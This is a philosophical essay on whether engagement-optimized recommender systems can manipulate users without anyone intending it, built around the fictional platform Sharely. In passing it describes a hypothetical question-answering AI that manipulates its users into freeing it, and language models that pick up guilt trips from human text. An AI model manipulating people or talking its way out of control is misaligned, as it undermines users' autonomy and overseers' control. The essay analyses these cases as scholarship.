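# Detecting Manipulation by Systems That No One Intended to Manipulate

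## What manipulation is, and why intention is hard to find in an engagement-driven system

Manipulation is a kind of influence that philosophers commonly distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion, though they disagree about its exact definition. In everyday speech the manipulator is a person, such as a friend who sulks until he gets his way or a seller who talks up a bad car. More recently, philosophers, lawyers and regulators have begun to use the word for websites, apps and social media feeds as well. It is harder to apply there because a company can repeatedly adjust a product to raise clicks, viewing time or approval and end up steering people in ways that would look manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody planned it. Anyone who wants to detect this kind of manipulation has to decide what would count as finding it.

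*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), opens with a hypothetical example. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons have failed to move her, and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try instead, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his option, making her feel guilty, nagging her, making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, and threatening to withdraw his friendship. Not everyone will call all ten manipulation, and the details matter. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, for example, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

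*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two related forms of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion narrows their options until the only sensible course is the one the coercer wants. Both usually happen in the open. Much of what Irving might do fits neither description, but the same is true of a good deal of harmless behavior. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for judging what he is like from day to day, but it would be odd to accuse him of manipulation. A definition of manipulation therefore has to do more than rule out rational persuasion and coercion.

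### Three families of definition

Noggle sorts most of the proposals into three rough groups. In one, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The standard example is subliminal advertising as it is popularly (and probably wrongly) imagined, where a message the viewer never notices makes him buy a drink. Taken strictly, this definition excludes all of Irving's tactics, since Tonya keeps deliberating under each of them. Susser and colleagues hold a looser version, on which the influence must be hidden from the target. Nagging and guilt trips are a problem for this version because people generally notice them. Susser and colleagues suspect that an obvious guilt trip is a covert one that failed. An even looser version says that manipulation brings any non-rational factor into a decision, but this is too broad because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body.

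A second family treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, excessive guilt, or attention fixed on a minor point. Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello's jealousy, fits this view well, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does not, because he deceives nobody about what he wants.

The remaining idea is that manipulation works through pressure. In an early account from medical ethics, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This kind of pressure makes an option less attractive without removing it. Most authors who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, and pure misdirection involves no pressure.

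Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which leaves open what the two have in common. Noggle argued in 2025 that both induce mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgment. Felicia Ackerman, Shlomo Cohen and others doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover everything people call manipulation.

What someone investigating a website should look for depends on which family of definitions they choose. If manipulation is hidden influence, they should find out whether users noticed it. If it is trickery, they should look for false beliefs or misplaced feelings, and if it is pressure, they should look at how refusing makes a user worse off. An investigator could study all of this without asking what anyone at the company intended, but most definitions also require intent.

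### The intention condition

The intention condition is the claim that an influence is manipulation only if a manipulator intends, consciously or not, to affect the target. Authors disagree about how much the manipulator must intend. In a 1996 paper, Noggle set a demanding standard, under which the manipulator must try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator himself accepts for them. On that view, a man who passes on a false rumor he believes has not manipulated anyone.

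Marcia Baron's 2014 account of the *mens rea* (guilty state of mind) of manipulation requires less, accepting a mixture of intent and recklessness. The intent is "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants", and the recklessness is pursuing that aim with too little concern for the other person as an agent with their own decisions to make. Baron adds that manipulators may be unaware of having the aim. Susser and colleagues also require intention, defining manipulation as influencing people's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

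In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) distinguish two easily confused requirements about intention. The general requirement is only that a manipulator can form intentions and act on them. Noggle's 1996 account is an example of the specific requirement, that the intention must have a particular content. This difference matters for companies, which plainly pursue some aims but may not pursue the relevant one.

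There are good reasons to accept some version of the intention condition. Baron imagines someone apologizing for manipulating another person, saying they didn't realize they were doing it and would have stopped had they known. The condition explains why this apology sounds strange. Manipulation also seems to be something we can always blame or praise people for, and we blame and praise only those who can form intentions. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, add that one person's yawn makes others yawn automatically, bypassing their reason, yet nobody manipulates anyone by yawning. They argue that without an intention condition, a definition based only on the means of influence will cover almost everything.

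These arguments have limits. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. It is plausible that Joan is manipulating them without consciously intending to. That odd apology is evidence about how people use a word they learned to use on cases in which one person influenced another.

### Systems that people adjust to raise a number

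Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so their income depends on attention. An engagement metric is a count of user behavior, such as clicks, minutes watched, shares, or return visits per day, that stands in for attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* why companies settle for such counts. They may want revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic good, but software can't use those goals to decide which post to show someone at a given moment. It relies on signals such as clicks and skipped videos because they are available immediately and for every item.

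A recommender system is the software that selects and orders the items each user sees. A second paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the same three stages in the feeds of five platforms. The system picks candidates from a large pool, scores each one largely by predicting what the user would do with it, and assembles the feed mostly in order of score, with adjustments for variety and advertisements in between. In Narayanan's 2023 account, Facebook's score was a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube's was the time it expected a person to spend watching. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, but it changed the metric after sexualized and misleading preview images spread across the site. The people who made those images presumably knew what they were doing, whereas YouTube's engineers had only decided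 to count clicks.

Companies also test the product around the feed with A/B tests, which randomly assign people to one of two versions and compare the results on a chosen measure. Suppose a company wants more people to open its app in the evening. It notifies one random group that there are new posts and another that their friends are out tonight. If the second message brings more people back, the company keeps it and later tests it against a third. The result shows which message scored higher, but not why. People may have been glad to learn that their friends were out, or they may have felt left out.

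Optimization means repeatedly adjusting a system to raise a chosen measure, whether by hand, by testing variants or by machine learning. With machine learning, no employee has to think of the variants. The model receives a positive signal when a user stays longer or clicks, and otherwise a negative signal that changes its internal weights. Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever raises some target behavior, such as buying a product. He finds it plausible that the algorithm would end up using influences we would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately.

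Older technologies have also caused harm that nobody intended. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper on feeds says that American road deaths per mile driven rose in the early 1960s, partly because cars had become heavier and manufacturers had replaced fabric with chrome. They made these choices to sell cars, not to hurt anybody. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, adds in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that with feeds, as with cars, the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable. Outsiders can crash-test cars and count road deaths, but according to the Knight paper, nobody outside the large platforms can collect comparable data on what feeds do to people.

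### Alice and Sharely

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) combines these elements in an example. One evening Alice logs into Sharely, a fictional social media site, and scrolls past several photos of friends at parties and clubs. She grows dissatisfied with her life, especially with all the evenings she has lately spent at home. Then she sees an advertisement for a ticket seller. She follows it, finds a concert the next weekend by a band she vaguely likes, asks her friend Brandon to come, and buys two tickets. Graff later adds that Alice had planned to spend her free evenings learning French.

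A neural network arranged what Alice saw. Sharely's parent company, Telos, rewards it for the time users spend on the site and the advertisements they click. The network has learned from earlier users' behavior that people with profiles like hers tend to click on advertisements for late-night events after seeing friends at such events, especially in the evening. It has no theory of loneliness or envy. Graff concedes that real platforms are messier. They usually run separate algorithms for posts, search and advertising, and combine them with staff-chosen settings, advertisers' wishes and human moderation. Models that predict engagement still determine much of what users see.

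In a variation on the story, Alice sees no advertisement, but she has been looking at the same photos and feels just as low when Brandon happens to write and invite her to the concert. She says yes for the same poor reasons. Few people would say that Brandon manipulated her, since he didn't know what state she was in. Graff takes this to refute the view that any influence that makes someone decide badly is manipulation. Brandon's message and Sharely's feed can have the same effect on Alice, so any difference between them must lie in what produced the influence. The traditional candidate is someone's intention.

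### Three places to look for the intention

Telos itself is the obvious candidate, but philosophers disagree about whether a company can intend anything, and most theories of group intention trace it back to the intentions of individual members. One could avoid this dispute by saying that a company has an intention whenever supposing so makes its decisions and statements easier to explain or predict. Graff objects on practical grounds that companies control what they say so carefully that their statements are poor evidence. Where the evidence is good enough to establish an aim, the aim will probably be too general, such as earning more from advertising.

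A company can do things that none of its staff intended. Graff cites the ethicists Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who point out that a harm may be foreseeable for an organization as a whole even though no individual in it could reasonably have foreseen it. People cannot intend a harm they could not foresee. At Telos, one engineer might have chosen the metric, another trained the network, and a sales team signed up the ticket seller, without any of them ever thinking about lonely people in the evening. Each could truthfully deny having planned Alice's purchase. The argument is strongest when a system is launched. Staff who later see test results may learn why a feature works, and from then on keeping it is somebody's decision.

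That leaves the network, but whether algorithms have intentions is highly controversial, and Graff thinks that people who want to resist harmful influence online should not rely on a claim so many others reject. Nys and Engelen don't rely on it either. They see a feed as a tool, like a billboard, and we can ask whether an advertiser is manipulating people with a billboard without attributing intentions to the billboard.

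### The case that companies do intend it

Nys and Engelen accept the intention condition and argue that companies meet it. They discuss online environments that private firms deliberately design for commercial ends, from booking sites to YouTube. Firms spend heavily on these environments to get users to do what benefits the firm, and they tend to hide this behind the appearance of a personal service. Netflix, for example, presents a row of recommendations as based on what the viewer has watched. As evidence of purpose, Nys and Engelen quote Google's advice to app makers: "to maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app".

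Nys and Engelen expect companies to deny that they manipulate users. A firm can say that it only offers stimuli that predictably get results, and that it would be happy for users to gamble or buy beauty products entirely of their own accord. Nys and Engelen answer that a product's design can reveal more than the firm's statements. If tiredness weakens people's control over their choices and a product is built to tire them, the denial carries little weight. They also draw on Baron's mixture of intent and recklessness. On her account, a firm that wants the sale and does not care how it comes about has the state of mind that manipulation requires.

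Graff replies that the Google sentence proves very little, because it shows that Google wants its customers to earn money but not what kind of influence they should use to do so. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against another piece of Nys and Engelen's evidence. Sean Parker, Facebook's founding president, said in 2017 that the site had worked by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" to take up as much of people's time and attention as it could. His statement does describe a kind of influence, but it is one man's recollection of a general design, and it would not establish that anyone had planned what a ranking model showed a particular user on a particular evening.

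The disagreement is over how much an intention has to contain. If it is enough that a firm wants to profit from users' behavior and is careless about how it does so, Telos qualifies. But nearly every online seller wants to profit from what its customers do, so only the carelessness would distinguish manipulative firms from honest ones. Nys and Engelen come close to accepting this, since they find the same indifference in commercial designs that help people do what they want, such as fitness apps that get them to exercise. If the intention must instead be to exploit Alice's dissatisfaction, there may be no such intention anywhere in Telos.

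Nys and Engelen warn against dropping intention and looking only at effects. People decide under non-rational influences all the time, so we can't assume that Alice would have chosen more rationally without Sharely. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a platform can leave people worse off than life's ordinary distractions do. Showing this would require comparing Alice's evening with one spent with a different feed or none. Telos holds much of the material for that comparison: the metric, the A/B test results, and the record of which posts came before which clicks. Alice can say whether this was the evening she wanted. This material need not contain evidence of a purpose, so an investigator would need to know what else in it could show that Sharely had manipulated her.

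## Defining manipulation by its influence and by what explains that influence

Records like Sharely's could at least show what a feed does to people like Alice. Some philosophers define manipulation by the influence itself and not by anyone's state of mind, which makes their definitions influence-centered accounts. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson develop one in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), and add a requirement about why the influence occurs.

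The four philosophers begin with Oracle AI, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that can only answer questions. People who study such machines worry that it could talk its users into setting it free, perhaps by being so warm in conversation that one of them became attached to it. They readily call this manipulation, though whether the machine would have intentions is an open question. Pepp and colleagues want to make sense of the word without settling that question first. They also have existing software in mind, including the systems that recommend YouTube videos and choose advertisements for Facebook users.

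### Wood and Barnhill

They build on two earlier accounts. In 2014 the philosopher Allen Wood wrote that manipulation works on people's choices by getting around their reasoning or undermining it, and that it disrupts the ways of choosing they would endorse if they thought the matter through clearly and without error. His account requires neither intention nor a manipulator with a mind. He describes "manipulation without a manipulator", in which the free market or the institution of advertising manipulates people although no individual or group does. In his view, both encourage people to think mainly of their own lives and the near future, and to believe that they owe nothing to anyone beyond their families and others close to them.

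According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wood also objects to defining manipulation as wrong, the way murder is defined as wrongful killing. He wants the word to describe facts, so that we first identify what happened and then argue about whether it was wrong. This suits an investigator, who could establish that a website subverts its users' decisions before anyone decides whom to blame.

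Anne Barnhill, also in 2014, defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in the person's self-interest. The word "directly" distinguishes changing someone's attitudes from changing their options. A shop changes a customer's options by cutting a price, and changes the customer's attitudes by making the old price look like a bargain. Barnhill leaves open whether manipulation also requires intention, because people's intuitions differ.

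Pepp and colleagues think Facebook's advertising system would count as a manipulator on Barnhill's definition. It may lead someone to want shoes they can't afford, to feel enthusiastic about a candidate who doesn't represent their interests, or to believe a quick diet will work after several have failed.

Graff points out a drawback of leaving out the manipulator's mind. Under Noggle's 1996 account, the standards could come from the manipulator. If Iago himself thinks that Othello's jealousy is unwarranted, nobody else has to work out how jealous a husband should be. Sharely's network has no beliefs about how much envy is appropriate, so whoever accuses it of manipulation has to supply the standard.

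### Bypassing reason and exploiting a bias

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow a standard if it means that manipulation leaves out deliberation altogether. Read that way, it excluded all of Irving's tactics, and it would also exclude Sharely and nearly every other website. Alice followed a link, picked a concert and asked a friend along, so she was deliberating for most of the evening. The philosopher Eric Cave's account of what he calls motive manipulation extends the idea to influences that engage motives the person isn't conscious of.

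A weaker reading requires only that people don't understand how something is influencing them. Alan Strudler thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behavior only because that person is unaware of it. This covers many cases of exploiting a bias, meaning a shortcut or regular error in people's judgment. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die, even though the two statements contain the same information. Biases are therefore fairly easy to test for. A company could use an ordinary A/B test to present the same facts in two ways and see whether people choose differently.

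However, finding that a bias affected a choice does not show that anyone exploited it. The surgeon has to give one of the two figures, or at least give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and a feed has to put some post at the top. Some defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve people's decisions) conclude that choosing the presentation deliberately can't be manipulative. Noggle disagrees, and imagines Jones on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. Everyone is bumping into everyone else, so Jones bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The unavoidable jostling does not excuse him. But his shove differs from the rest of the bumping because of its purpose, so a definition that leaves out intention needs another way to make that distinction.

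On the loosest reading, influence that works through any non-rational factor is manipulation. Joseph Raz comes close to this reading when he writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". It would cover much moral argument as well as graphic warnings about smoking. When we appeal to the Golden Rule, we ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do, and this often affects their feelings more than their grasp of the facts. One could reply that emotions are part of reason, but then we would have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and that is close to what we wanted the definition to tell us.

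*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) runs into the same difficulty with AI systems that communicate in ordinary language. It proposes a definition of manipulation for them that does not require intent, but acknowledges that the definition may be too broad. It could cover a joke that depends on the listener briefly believing something false, or a story that plays on the reader's emotions or has an unexpected twist.

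Other philosophers look for harm to deliberation. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, uses non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. This account excludes most jokes, but Noggle objects to accounts of this kind because there are many notions of a reason, and we need to know which one manipulation interferes with. In Alice's case, the concert may have been a good decision if her reasons come from whatever would make her happier this month, but she should have stayed at home with her French if they come from the plans she has already made.

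### The mud and the stranger

Even with a perfect account of bad influence, an inanimate object could still count as a manipulator. Pepp and colleagues describe Jane, who learned a rhyme as a child about stepping on cracks and breaking your mother's back, and has avoided pavement cracks ever since. One day she mistakes an unusually thin, straight streak of mud for a crack. She now believes something false, wants to avoid a harmless spot, and feels anxious for no good reason, so by Barnhill's definition the mud has manipulated her.

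Switching to another of the definitions covered so far doesn't help. Jane's superstition bypasses her reason, the streak deceives her, and her fear pressures her to step aside. Yet hardly anyone would say the mud manipulated her.

A person, and not just mud, can influence someone without manipulating them. Suppose Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, is overcome with longing for the excitement of that relationship, and decides to buy alcohol to drink later. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires and emotions for the worse but has not manipulated him.

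Pepp and colleagues note that one could accept these results and say that the mud and the stranger do manipulate people, but they prefer to add an explanatory condition. Suppose that some behavior or feature of X influences Y in a certain way, where X may be a person, an animal, an institution or a machine. This is manipulation only if the behavior or feature occurs in X partly because it tends to influence Y, or others relevantly like Y, in that way.

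The effect that cracks have on Jane doesn't explain why the mud looks like one, and the effect of the stranger's appearance on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way. Facebook, by contrast, shows someone an advertisement partly because that person is likely to respond to it. The word "partly" is needed because the choice also depends on the advertiser's bid and how much Facebook stands to earn. The phrase "others relevantly like Y" is needed because software usually learns from other people before it interacts with the person it influences.

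In a later blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), they give the example of an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of every political persuasion gun advertisements and far-right videos calling for insurrection. Some viewers like the videos, and others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen. Still, the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. Making that comparison requires an estimate of how much people would have rationally chosen to watch.

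The explanatory condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. If a publisher keeps a clear diagram in a textbook because it helps students understand, the diagram's influence on readers partly explains why it is there, but nobody would call it manipulative. Pepp and colleagues therefore suggest combining the condition with an account like Barnhill's. An investigator would then have to show both that a feature makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions worse and that its tendency to do so helps explain why the feature is there.

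The condition also makes it possible for Wood's claims about markets and advertising to be false. Advertisers may repeat jingles because a tune stuck in someone's head produces a fleeting wish to buy the product. The market may hide the wider consequences of what people buy because this leads to short-sighted purchases that keep the market going. Pepp and colleagues admit that these explanations are just-so stories, but they think that if nothing like them is true, it is much less plausible that advertising and capitalism manipulate anyone.

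Imitation is a harder case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that AI systems can learn manipulative behavior from human data even if their designers don't intend it. Suppose a language model trained only to imitate internet text produces a guilt trip. It does so because guilt trips are common in the text, not because its own guilt trips have worked. But they may be common in the text because they tend to work on people, in which case their influence is indirectly part of the explanation. Whether an indirect link is enough for the definition depends on how broadly one reads "partly because".

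### Joan and Sharely

Manne's gift-giver, Joan, meets the condition. Pepp and colleagues think she gives her neglectful relatives extravagant presents partly because such presents tend to make them feel guilty, whatever she consciously intends. Manne agrees that Joan is manipulative, but thinks this requires some motive to influence the relatives, perhaps an unconscious one. Without it, Manne thinks, they might only feel manipulated. For Pepp and colleagues, an unconscious motive is one of several things that can connect a behavior to its effect.

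Manne also discusses Neal, the narrator of a David Foster Wallace story, who tries not to be manipulative but can't seem to help it. He needs other people to see him in certain ways, and he keeps doing whatever makes them do so. That effect helps explain why his behavior continues, despite his conscious intention not to manipulate people.

Graff applies the condition to Alice's evening and finds that it distinguishes Brandon's invitation from Sharely's feed. Brandon would have sent the same message at the same time even if it had not reached Alice at a low moment. Sharely's network arranged her feed as it did because similar feeds had led similar users to click on advertisements in the evening.

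This argument does not show that the party photos got clicks by impairing users' judgment. The condition holds only if earlier users clicked partly because the photos made them feel inadequate or otherwise led them to decide badly. Perhaps most of them were looking for something to do at the weekend, and the photos reminded them that they enjoy going out. In that case Alice's dissatisfaction would be a side effect, and Sharely would have manipulated her no more than the mud manipulated Jane.

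Pepp and colleagues close the same gap quickly in the case of Facebook. They write that the system displays an advertisement because it is likely to get clicks, and that it is likely to get clicks because of its likely influence on the user's attitudes and decisions "in the relevant ways". The second explanation will be true of only some advertisements. The records at Telos can show which sequences led to clicks, but to learn why people clicked, someone would have to ask them or measure how they felt before and after seeing the photos.

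### Loose talk or a better concept

Pepp and colleagues describe three things a person might be doing when they say that a machine manipulates people, and point out that the three are incompatible.

The most conservative approach is to argue that our existing concept of manipulation already covers machines. The explanatory condition would then be part of an analysis of what the word means now. Someone who shares Baron's view that manipulation requires a certain state of mind will reject this analysis.

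Another option is to use "manipulation" loosely when we talk about algorithms, just as we say that a crime scene suggests a burglary without believing that the scene is a witness. Talking about algorithms as if they had aims might help us predict what they will do, criticize their developers and think about regulation, even if no algorithm has ever manipulated anyone in the strict sense. But this way of talking can mislead. Pepp and colleagues consider whether treating a tobacco company as a manipulative person would only confuse us about how it works, however much it deserved criticism. They also allow that we might do better to stop applying the notion of manipulation to machines, though they doubt it.

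The remaining option follows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's method of asking what legitimate purposes a concept serves and then adopting whichever version serves them best, even if it departs from current usage. One purpose of a concept of manipulation is to prevent harmful influence, so it is useful to pick out things that produce such influence repeatedly. Misleading streaks of mud are too varied and numerous to be worth preventing one by one. A feature that persists because it impairs people's judgment is a better target, since it will keep impairing their judgment.

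Pepp and colleagues also have a regulatory reason to leave intention out. To regulate manipulative people, officials would have to make legally binding judgments about what those people believed and intended, and the judgments would often be wrong. Pepp and colleagues think such regulation would probably be undesirable anyway. They expect it to be easier to judge fairly what an influence does and what keeps it going. But what keeps it going may be harder to judge than they suggest, given how hard it is to say why Sharely's users clicked.

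Pepp and colleagues find the revised concept the most promising of the three, although Noggle lists their proposal among views on which technologies manipulate in a looser sense. They doubt that there is a single ordinary concept to analyze and suspect that people have a cluster of related ones. Barnhill goes further in her chapter in the same volume. She argues that philosophers should find out what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, then ask whether influence of that kind is a problem, and spend less time asking whether it really is manipulation.

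Someone examining a product needs much the same evidence whether the condition is meant to capture the existing concept of manipulation or a revised one, but the choice affects what the result means. If the condition is part of the existing concept, a company that meets it and denies manipulating anyone is saying something false. If it belongs to a revised concept, the denial may be true in the ordinary sense of "manipulation," and the finding is instead a reason to regulate the product.

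### Objections from Baron and Graff

Baron objects that it is a stretch to say the institution of advertising manipulates people. She would rather say that advertisers do, individually or in groups. Pepp and colleagues think this works better for advertising than for capitalism, because the effects Wood describes would be difficult to trace to particular people. They add that customs surrounding family, marriage and child-rearing also shape people's choices, often against their reason and interests, with no identifiable manipulator.

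These customs may support Baron's position as much as they weaken it. A custom that survives partly because it makes people ashamed to leave their families could satisfy the explanatory condition, yet many people would hesitate to say that it manipulates anyone. A defender of the existing concept has to explain that hesitation. The hesitation matters less to someone who wants a revised concept for regulating software, as long as the concept does not also commit them to regulating marriage customs.

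Baron's objection also raises the question of who is responsible for a recommender's behavior. In their 2024 post, Pepp and colleagues identify the algorithm itself as the manipulator, but they do not conclude that the company is blameless. They think companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing algorithms that might manipulate people.

Graff thinks the explanatory condition is an improvement, but he objects that it is often hard to tell what explains a particular instance of online influence, and often impossible to explain the outputs of a complex neural network. We can't show that Sharely's network met the condition if we can't explain why it showed Alice those photos.

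One can reply to this without tracing the network's calculations. Graff asked whether Brandon would have sent the same message if it had affected Alice differently, and he didn't need to know what Brandon was thinking to ask it. One can ask a similar question about a network by changing what it is rewarded for and seeing whether the feature persists. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also suggests a counterfactual comparison for his own definition, between the method of influence someone chose and the one they would have chosen if they had wanted to show people their reasons.

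Suppose Telos trains a second copy of the network on the same data, but without rewarding it for advertisement clicks. If the party photos no longer lead up to advertisements for concerts, the reward for clicks was probably part of the reason they did before. This is close to what researchers mean when they say an AI system has an incentive. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward, or reduces its loss, during training.

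But this experiment would only connect the sequence to clicks. To connect it to bad decisions, Telos could train a third copy and reward it only for clicks that users still thought sensible the next day. If the sequence disappeared from that copy as well, that would suggest it had depended on clicks people came to regret. Regret is an imperfect sign of impaired judgment, since someone may regret a reasonable ticket purchase because the band played badly.

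A negative result would be harder to interpret. The sequence might persist after the change because photos of friends also keep people on the site, and Telos still rewards the network for that. Even then, advertisement clicks could have been enough to produce the sequence in the original network. Networks trained in the same way can also turn out differently by chance, so Telos would need to train several of each kind. The test could explain only a pattern across many users, not why the network showed Alice those particular photos that evening. That may be enough, because the condition allows for a tendency to influence people relevantly like her.

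Outsiders usually can't run such an experiment, because they don't have the network or the data. Even observing a recommender in use is difficult without its owners' permission, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A company that never ran the experiment could therefore keep saying that nobody knows why its feed looks the way it does. Graff argues that Telos would still be responsible, because it released its algorithm on potentially vulnerable users and so took a risk with their autonomy that it knew or should have known about.

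## Indifference, risk to autonomy and lack of endorsement as alternative tests

Deciding whether Sharely meets the explanatory condition requires knowing why earlier users clicked, and Telos can make money without finding out. Other philosophers have proposed tests that don't depend on why users clicked. Michael Klenk considers whether an influence was selected, even in part, for showing people their reasons. Joris Graff considers the risk to people's autonomy, and Christian Tarsney considers whether people would endorse the resulting choices.

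### The guilt trip and the hidden-influence view

Klenk defends his account by arguing against Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation is always hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), he uses an example from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, considers dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels very guilty and cancels. Mike hides nothing, and Janice may know exactly why he is saying these things. His guilt trip succeeds, which counts against Susser and colleagues' suspicion that an obvious guilt trip is a failed attempt at a covert one.

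Klenk adds an online case in which Zaire, a marketer and expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She has no plans to have children, knows why she is seeing the advertisements and does her best to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have them. One could reply that Zaire understands targeting in general but doesn't notice how each advertisement affects her. That reply doesn't work for the guilt trip, because Janice can see both what Mike wants and how he is trying to get it.

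Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, an influence would not have been manipulation if the target had uncovered it. He calls this implication the covertness counterfactual. Suppose a car dealer invites a customer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the new model. If the customer recognizes the appeal to his pride, the hidden-influence view implies that the dealer did not manipulate him, even though the dealer would have treated a more gullible customer the same way. The same would follow if the customer merely made a lucky guess. Klenk thinks the view also implies that victims who could have seen through a trick are partly at fault. And it encourages governments to teach the public to be more alert, which is politically easier than regulating companies.

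The complaint about the dealer is weaker than Klenk suggests. A lie doesn't deceive someone who sees through it, but we can still blame the liar for trying. Similarly, someone who thinks that manipulation must be hidden could say that the dealer attempted to manipulate. The guilt trip is harder for them to answer because Mike doesn't try to hide anything. If Klenk is right about Mike, then Telos can't clear itself of manipulation by showing that its users understand how Sharely chooses their posts.

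Secrecy had one use in a definition, which was to separate manipulation from coercion. Klenk gives up that separation and allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation that also involves force and a greater loss of agency.

### Influence chosen without regard to reasons

Under Klenk's 2022 definition, a manipulator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be to do so. Klenk explains that the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had not shown the person those reasons, though the manipulator need not be aware of this.

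Under this definition, whether someone manipulates depends on how he picks his method, regardless of whether good reasons exist. New York may really be too dangerous for Janice, but Mike still manipulates her if he chose the guilt trip simply because it would work. Parents of small children often count as manipulators too, as do officials who design nudges, because they choose their methods for effectiveness, even though they may want what is best for the people they steer. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He originally called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that this made manipulators sound lazy, when many plan carefully.

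The same words can therefore be manipulative in one conversation and innocent in another. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Software that scanned messages for manipulative wording would miss the difference because it lies in why the speaker chose the sentence.

The 2022 definition makes it easier to find an intention at Telos, since nobody there has to have planned to exploit Alice's dissatisfaction. But it doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to have aimed to influence her.

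In his 2024 paper, Klenk therefore allows a function to take the place of the aim. He discusses a kind of automated A/B testing, described by the designer Harry Brignull, in which the software runs the test and then installs the winning design itself. A shop owner who turns this on may want only more sales, but the winner may be a dark pattern, an interface design that steers users toward choices they would not otherwise make. The owner never intended to trick anyone, so an account based on the intention to trick would miss the case. Klenk thinks we can still say that the owner acts manipulatively, because the owner was indifferent to how the design got its results. The indifference account is strongest in this case, since it explains what is wrong with the owner's conduct without assuming an intention to trick.

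The shop owner at least wants sales, but Klenk thinks we can assess a recommender system without considering anyone's aims. The function of suggesting the next video is to keep people watching, and this doesn't include showing them reasons to watch. Likewise, a subscription that is tedious to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers intended.

Klenk does not settle on one account of what gives a feature its function. If the designers' plans do, an investigator is looking for intentions again. If a feature's function is the effect that explains why the feature is there, this part of his account comes close to the explanatory condition, and Klenk describes the view of Pepp and colleagues as related to his own. The two views would still differ, because Pepp and colleagues require that a tendency to influence people badly helps explain the feature, while Klenk requires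 only that a tendency to show people reasons does not explain it.

### Detecting indifference

Klenk has suggested two counterfactual tests for indifference. He applies one to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users notifications called "Mindful Moments", by asking whether the designers would still have chosen these notifications if they had not shown users any reasons to be mindful. If the designers would have, perhaps because the notifications bring people back to the app anyway, the notifications are manipulative. (Klenk writes that the answer "no" indicates manipulation, but his explanation of the definition requires "yes".) The other test, from 2024, compares the method someone used with the method they would have chosen to show people their reasons.

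These tests can give different results. Moti Gorin describes a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks she is acting manipulatively. The 2024 comparison doesn't count her as manipulative, because she would probably have used the same arguments if she had wanted to show voters their reasons. The Headspace question does, because she would have used anything that won votes. The 2024 comparison can also wrongly count someone as manipulative. If a designer sincerely tries to explain a product but does it badly, his explanation will differ from the ideal one even though he isn't indifferent.

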